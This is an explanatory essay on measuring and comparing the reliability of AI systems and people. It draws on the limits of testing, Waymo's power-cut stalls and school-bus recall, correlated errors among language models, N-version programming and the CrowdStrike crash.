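By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years for one unit. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore can't establish that software is safe enough for uses that require such a low failure rate.

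Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first is to track how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs and project the trend forward, which would require extrapolating far beyond any rate that the tests had measured. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Confirming that independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as the original problem.

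### Replies to the testing argument

A fleet in service gathers experience faster than any test. Even so, Waymo's fleet, which Infobae puts at about 4,000 cars, would need about 86 years of nonstop driving to reach 3 billion hours. A popular chatbot would take 300 days if people used it for a total of 10 million hours a day. But no catastrophe would be possible in most of those conversations, so they would add almost nothing to the relevant exposure. Users would also bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

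Evidence about a system's design can reduce the amount of testing. At the chemical plant, a computer might try to start the pump with the drain open once in 100,000 hours. A mechanical lock that prevents this might fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, the chance of a spill is:

(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 in a billion per hour

Engineers can test each part separately. The computer needs about 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 units could complete in about four months, and the lock needs 30,000 trials. Engineers must still show from the design that the two parts fail independently, for example because they share no power supply or sensor. This is easier for a simple lock than for a large neural network, whose workings they understand poorly. For an AI system, design evidence is therefore likely to be strongest for the limits placed around the model.

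Researchers can also study surrogate events, which are more common than disasters and may predict them. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 68 injury crashes for every fatal one. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 14 crashes with a known injury would correspond to about 0.2 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, compared with 1.1 for human drivers.

The ratio comes from human crashes, so it may not apply to crashes that humans rarely cause. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. Few human drivers would have done that, so a model of human crashes would probably not have predicted it. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that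 the software avoids typical human crashes, but they can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

A surrogate is also useful only if somebody records it. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Officials recorded 19 violations in Austin, Texas, including one while a student was crossing the street. These violations don't appear in crash rates if the car doesn't hit anyone. Waymo issued a software fix, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

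To validate a surrogate measure such as near misses, researchers would have to check that it predicts serious harm from the same kind of machine. For instance, they could see whether software versions with more near misses later had more injury crashes. They cannot do this for a disaster that has never happened.

### Test questions and medical practice

Comparisons of human and automated driving can use data from real roads. Many comparisons of AI with professionals use test questions instead, and good answers to those don't guarantee good results in practice.

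A 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a large gap between language models and members of the public in identifying medical conditions. The researchers wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to three models, which identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. They then gave 1,298 members of the public one scenario each and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could consult one of the models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

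People who consulted a model identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms when they described the problem. In other cases the model mentioned the right condition but the person didn't choose it. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

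The study's participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill, and the models it tested are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer would have to test them with people again to show this, because exams don't test the conversation. For a health service deciding whether to use a model, the relevant failure is a sick person who stays at home, regardless of whether the model or the patient made the mistake.

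### Chips, models and people on one scale

It might seem possible to put all the failure rates for AI systems and people in one list and see which is lowest. The numbers describe different things, however:

| Source of the rate | What counts as a failure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at ByteDance | An incident of silent corruption | Hours of use per GPU |
| AI agents in METR's tests | An unfinished or incorrect task | Attempts at tasks of a given length |
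| HEART's estimate for the pump restart | A step done wrongly | Restarts |

Even when machine and human failure rates are both expressed per hour, which looks more reliable depends on whether one counts a single chip or the whole cluster, and the data don't determine which to count. ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours come to about one per 2 million hours. A technician who restarts one pump in each eight-hour shift, with an error probability of 0.003, makes an error about once in 2,700 hours, or about 700 times as often as a single chip has an incident. But a training run with 16,000 such chips would have an incident about every five days, more than 20 times as often as the technician makes an error.

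The consequences differ too. The effect of a corrupted number often fades during training and never reaches a user, so many of the chip incidents are errors that don't become failures. The technician's error may also do no harm if a colleague notices the open valve. An agent's failed task counts as a failure under the test's definition, but it harms nobody because it happens in a test.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. METR includes tasks that agents fail half the time to find the limits of their ability, while the pump restart is a familiar job with a written procedure. A 50% failure rate on hour-long programming tasks therefore doesn't make an agent 167 times worse than a technician who makes an error in 0.3% of restarts. The human figure is also uncertain, because analysts using the same kinds of method can disagree considerably.

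Managers at the chemical plant could compare two complete ways of doing the same job by randomly assigning each restart either to a technician with a colleague who checks the valves or to a computer with a supervisor, then recording the number and size of spills. Suppose the true rates were 3 spills per 1,000 restarts for the people and 1 per 1,000 for the computer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 7,800 restarts in each group. A plant with one restart a day would take 43 years, but 100 similar plants that shared their records could finish in about five months.

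## Failures that strike many copies at once

If those 100 plants all ran the same control program, one bug could cause a spill at every plant on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables several components, copies or backups together. It differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. An average failure rate doesn't show how likely a common-cause failure is.

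### Equal averages, unequal risks

Take 1,000 units, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one unit fails per day, whatever the cause. If the units fail independently, the chance of exactly k failures in a day is:

P(k) = (ways to choose k units from 1,000) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1,000 − k)

Suppose each of 1,000 units fails about once in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more units fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If every failure instead comes from one shared cause, all 1,000 units fail together about once in 1,000 days.

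| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a day with ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The two fleets would be equally bad in the long run if every failure did the same harm regardless of what else happened that day, but harm often grows faster than the number of failures in a day. A city can cope with one broken ambulance a day, but not with losing all its ambulances for one day every three years.

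The fleet with the shared cause also tends to look safer, because it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a failure. If all the units succeed or fail together, such a year contains only 365 separate trials, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the daily risk of about 1 in 120. Counting all 365,000 unit-days as separate trials would wrongly lower that limit to about 1 in 120,000.

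### The beta-factor model

Most real systems lie between these extremes. The beta-factor model, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes, assigns a fraction β of each unit's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. If each unit fails with probability q, then for a unit and its backup:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a unit and its backup each fail once in a thousand uses (q = 0.001) and share no common causes of failure, both fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each unit's failures come from a common cause that disables every unit (β = 0.05), both fail together about 51 times in a million. A second backup hardly helps, because the common cause would still disable all three units 50 times in a million. At that point, engineers gain more by reducing β than by adding copies.

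A small β also matters in a large fleet. If common causes account for 1% of failures among the 1,000 units, all of them fail together once in 100,000 days on average. On any given day, this is about 90 times as likely as ten or more independent failures.

ReliaSoft's examples of common causes include vibration and temperature, but also miscalibration and improper maintenance. A technician who calibrates two gauges against the same faulty instrument miscalibrates both.

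Common-cause failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough data to measure β directly. They often estimate it by scoring the design against a checklist, which involves some judgement. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit. More detailed models assign separate probabilities to two, three or more units failing together.

### Programs that separate people wrote

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a majority vote decides the output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently.

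In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and their teachers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

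Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Different backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved students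 from both universities.

According to the published counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 tests in a million. With three programs chosen at random, at least two would have failed on the same test about 37 times in a million. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, compared with a factor of about 640 if the programs had failed independently. The real benefit could have been somewhat larger, because two failing programs don't always give the same wrong output.

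The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper concludes only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, which the numbers support.

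### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also ask several models to judge an answer and accept the majority judgment. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

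Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one set of results, covering 71 models and four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

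Random choice is a low bar, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the mistakes and the others 15% each, two unrelated models will agree 54% of the time:

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 0.54

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that, across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models failed together more often than chance, even after allowing for tempting wrong answers. The excess was about 14% of the largest possible. It was about half as large for pairs whose ordinary writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs. Nobody has yet shown that choosing such different models makes a combined system more reliable.

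The strongest models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts the average correlation r between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

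effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three, r was 0.56, so they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation, because every good judge will appear to make the same error wherever the key is wrong. This matters most for models that make few errors of their own.

Weaker models show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they estimated quantities, so 30 models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. A faulty answer key doesn't seem to explain this, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error only slightly.

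Adding weaker judges with more independent errors can help, but only if they aren't too inaccurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones and got an effective number of 3.8. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed group did best.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

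Pairwise comparisons can still miss the worst cases. Imagine three models that each fail half the time, with every pair failing together a quarter of the time, exactly as independence predicts. All three could fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none of them:

| Four equally likely questions | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C fail | None fail |
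| Question 2 | Only A fails | A and B fail |
| Question 3 | Only B fails | A and C fail |
| Question 4 | Only C fails | B and C fail |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.1% to 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Voting among the models cannot correct these failures, because every model got the answer wrong. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

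People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from the events being forecast, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different research, so the true difference could be smaller.

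### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of rules for detecting attacks to Windows computers that used its software, and they began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the software tried to read the 21st from memory beyond the end of the list of 20, and Windows crashed.

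Several of CrowdStrike's checks missed the same fault. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st item, and a separate validation program assumed that all 21 items would be available. The company also sent the file out without a staged release.

The CrowdStrike crash affected millions of computers around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file that caused it and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. A company with a mix of operating systems therefore lost only some of its computers.

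CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same day, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that had crashed could not start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online. CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs, made the software check the length of the list before reading it, and introduced staged releases. The product includes AI models, but an ordinary software fault caused the crashes.

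### Waymo cars in a power cut

A shared cause can also come from outside the AI system. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they successfully passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The company said in a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025) that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog and delayed responses.

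Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and the remote staff can answer 200 requests an hour. The staff would normally get about 100 requests an hour, and if the requests were independent, they would almost never get more than 200 in an hour. But if a power cut makes every car ask once an hour, the backlog grows by 800 requests an hour.

Waymo suspended its service that evening, and Mission Local (2025) reports that the cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

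Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company also told city officials that it had improved its training for emergency dispatchers and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses shared a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus.

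All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault, but they didn't all fail at once, because the fault only affected a car when it met a school bus in certain circumstances. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only if the copies meet its trigger at the same time, as they did in the power cut.

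Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall it filed in December required no further work. Waymo told Austin's schools in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but five of the 19 incidents the schools recorded came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the update. But every car had been updated by the time of the incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which NTSB is investigating, so either the repair was incomplete or those incidents had another cause.

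### People fail together too

Human mistakes, like failures in copies of a machine, can share a cause. People who learn from the same manual have the same gaps in their knowledge. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so even a very experienced 737 MAX pilot might not have known it existed. In the simulator tests at Halden, the same false water-level readings misled most crews.

Incentives and orders can also cause many people to make the same error at once. Sales targets at the US bank Wells Fargo led thousands of employees to open accounts that customers had not asked for. A mistaken order can send an army to the wrong place. Human error therefore has its own β, which is why THERP includes a correction for dependence between people.

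People still differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Some of the Halden crews were not misled by the false readings, and some bank employees refused to open the accounts. Runs of a single AI model vary too, but they all use the same weights, so a consistent mistake will recur wherever people use that model.

Once somebody finds a fault, machine copies are much easier to correct than people. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days, and any new car can start with the corrected software. Retraining 3,067 drivers would probably take much longer, and some would forget what they had learned. However, a faulty update can spread as quickly as a correction.

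### Staged release

In a staged release, a company tries an update on a few machines, often called canaries, before larger groups, and stops if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike has released new detection rules this way since the July 2024 crash. Trying the faulty update on a handful of ordinary Windows computers first would almost certainly have revealed the problem within minutes.

This works less well for faults with a rare trigger. Waymo's 12 citations over about 51 days come to roughly one per 13,000 car-days. If the company had tried the August release on 100 cars for a week, the chance of seeing a citation would have been only about 5%:

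1 − exp(−700 / 13,000) ≈ 5%

Many violations probably went unrecorded. If the true number were ten times the recorded number, the chance of at least one during the trial would rise to about 42%, but somebody would still have had to notice it.

Staged releases also fail to catch a fault if its trigger comes after the last stage. However slowly Waymo had released its software, the power cut would still have reached every car in the area at the same time. The same is true of a bug triggered by a particular date. Releasing a security update slowly also leaves the old flaw open to attackers for longer.

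### Diverse designs and independent fallback

Using different designs can limit how far a fault spreads. In the CrowdStrike case, for example, the fault didn't affect machines running Linux or macOS. Different designs cost more to build and maintain, however, and they protect only against faults that the designs don't share. If two programs correctly follow the same faulty specification, both will do the wrong thing. Buying AI models from different companies is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their models share many errors.

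Knight and Leveson describe two systems that used different programs more cautiously, without needing to determine which was right. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, movable parts of the wing. If the results differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. In either system, if both programs made the same mistake, their matching wrong answers would raise no alarm.

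A fallback of this kind needs a safe state to enter. A train can usually stop at a red signal, but a car that stops in the middle of a road can block an ambulance. The fallback also has to be independent of whatever caused the failure, so it shouldn't rely on the same power supply, network or software.

A backup must also be large enough. A remote team that can help a few cars at a time is a good backup for independent problems, but not for a citywide power cut. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Without that information, the city can't judge how well the cars would cope with another power cut or an earthquake.
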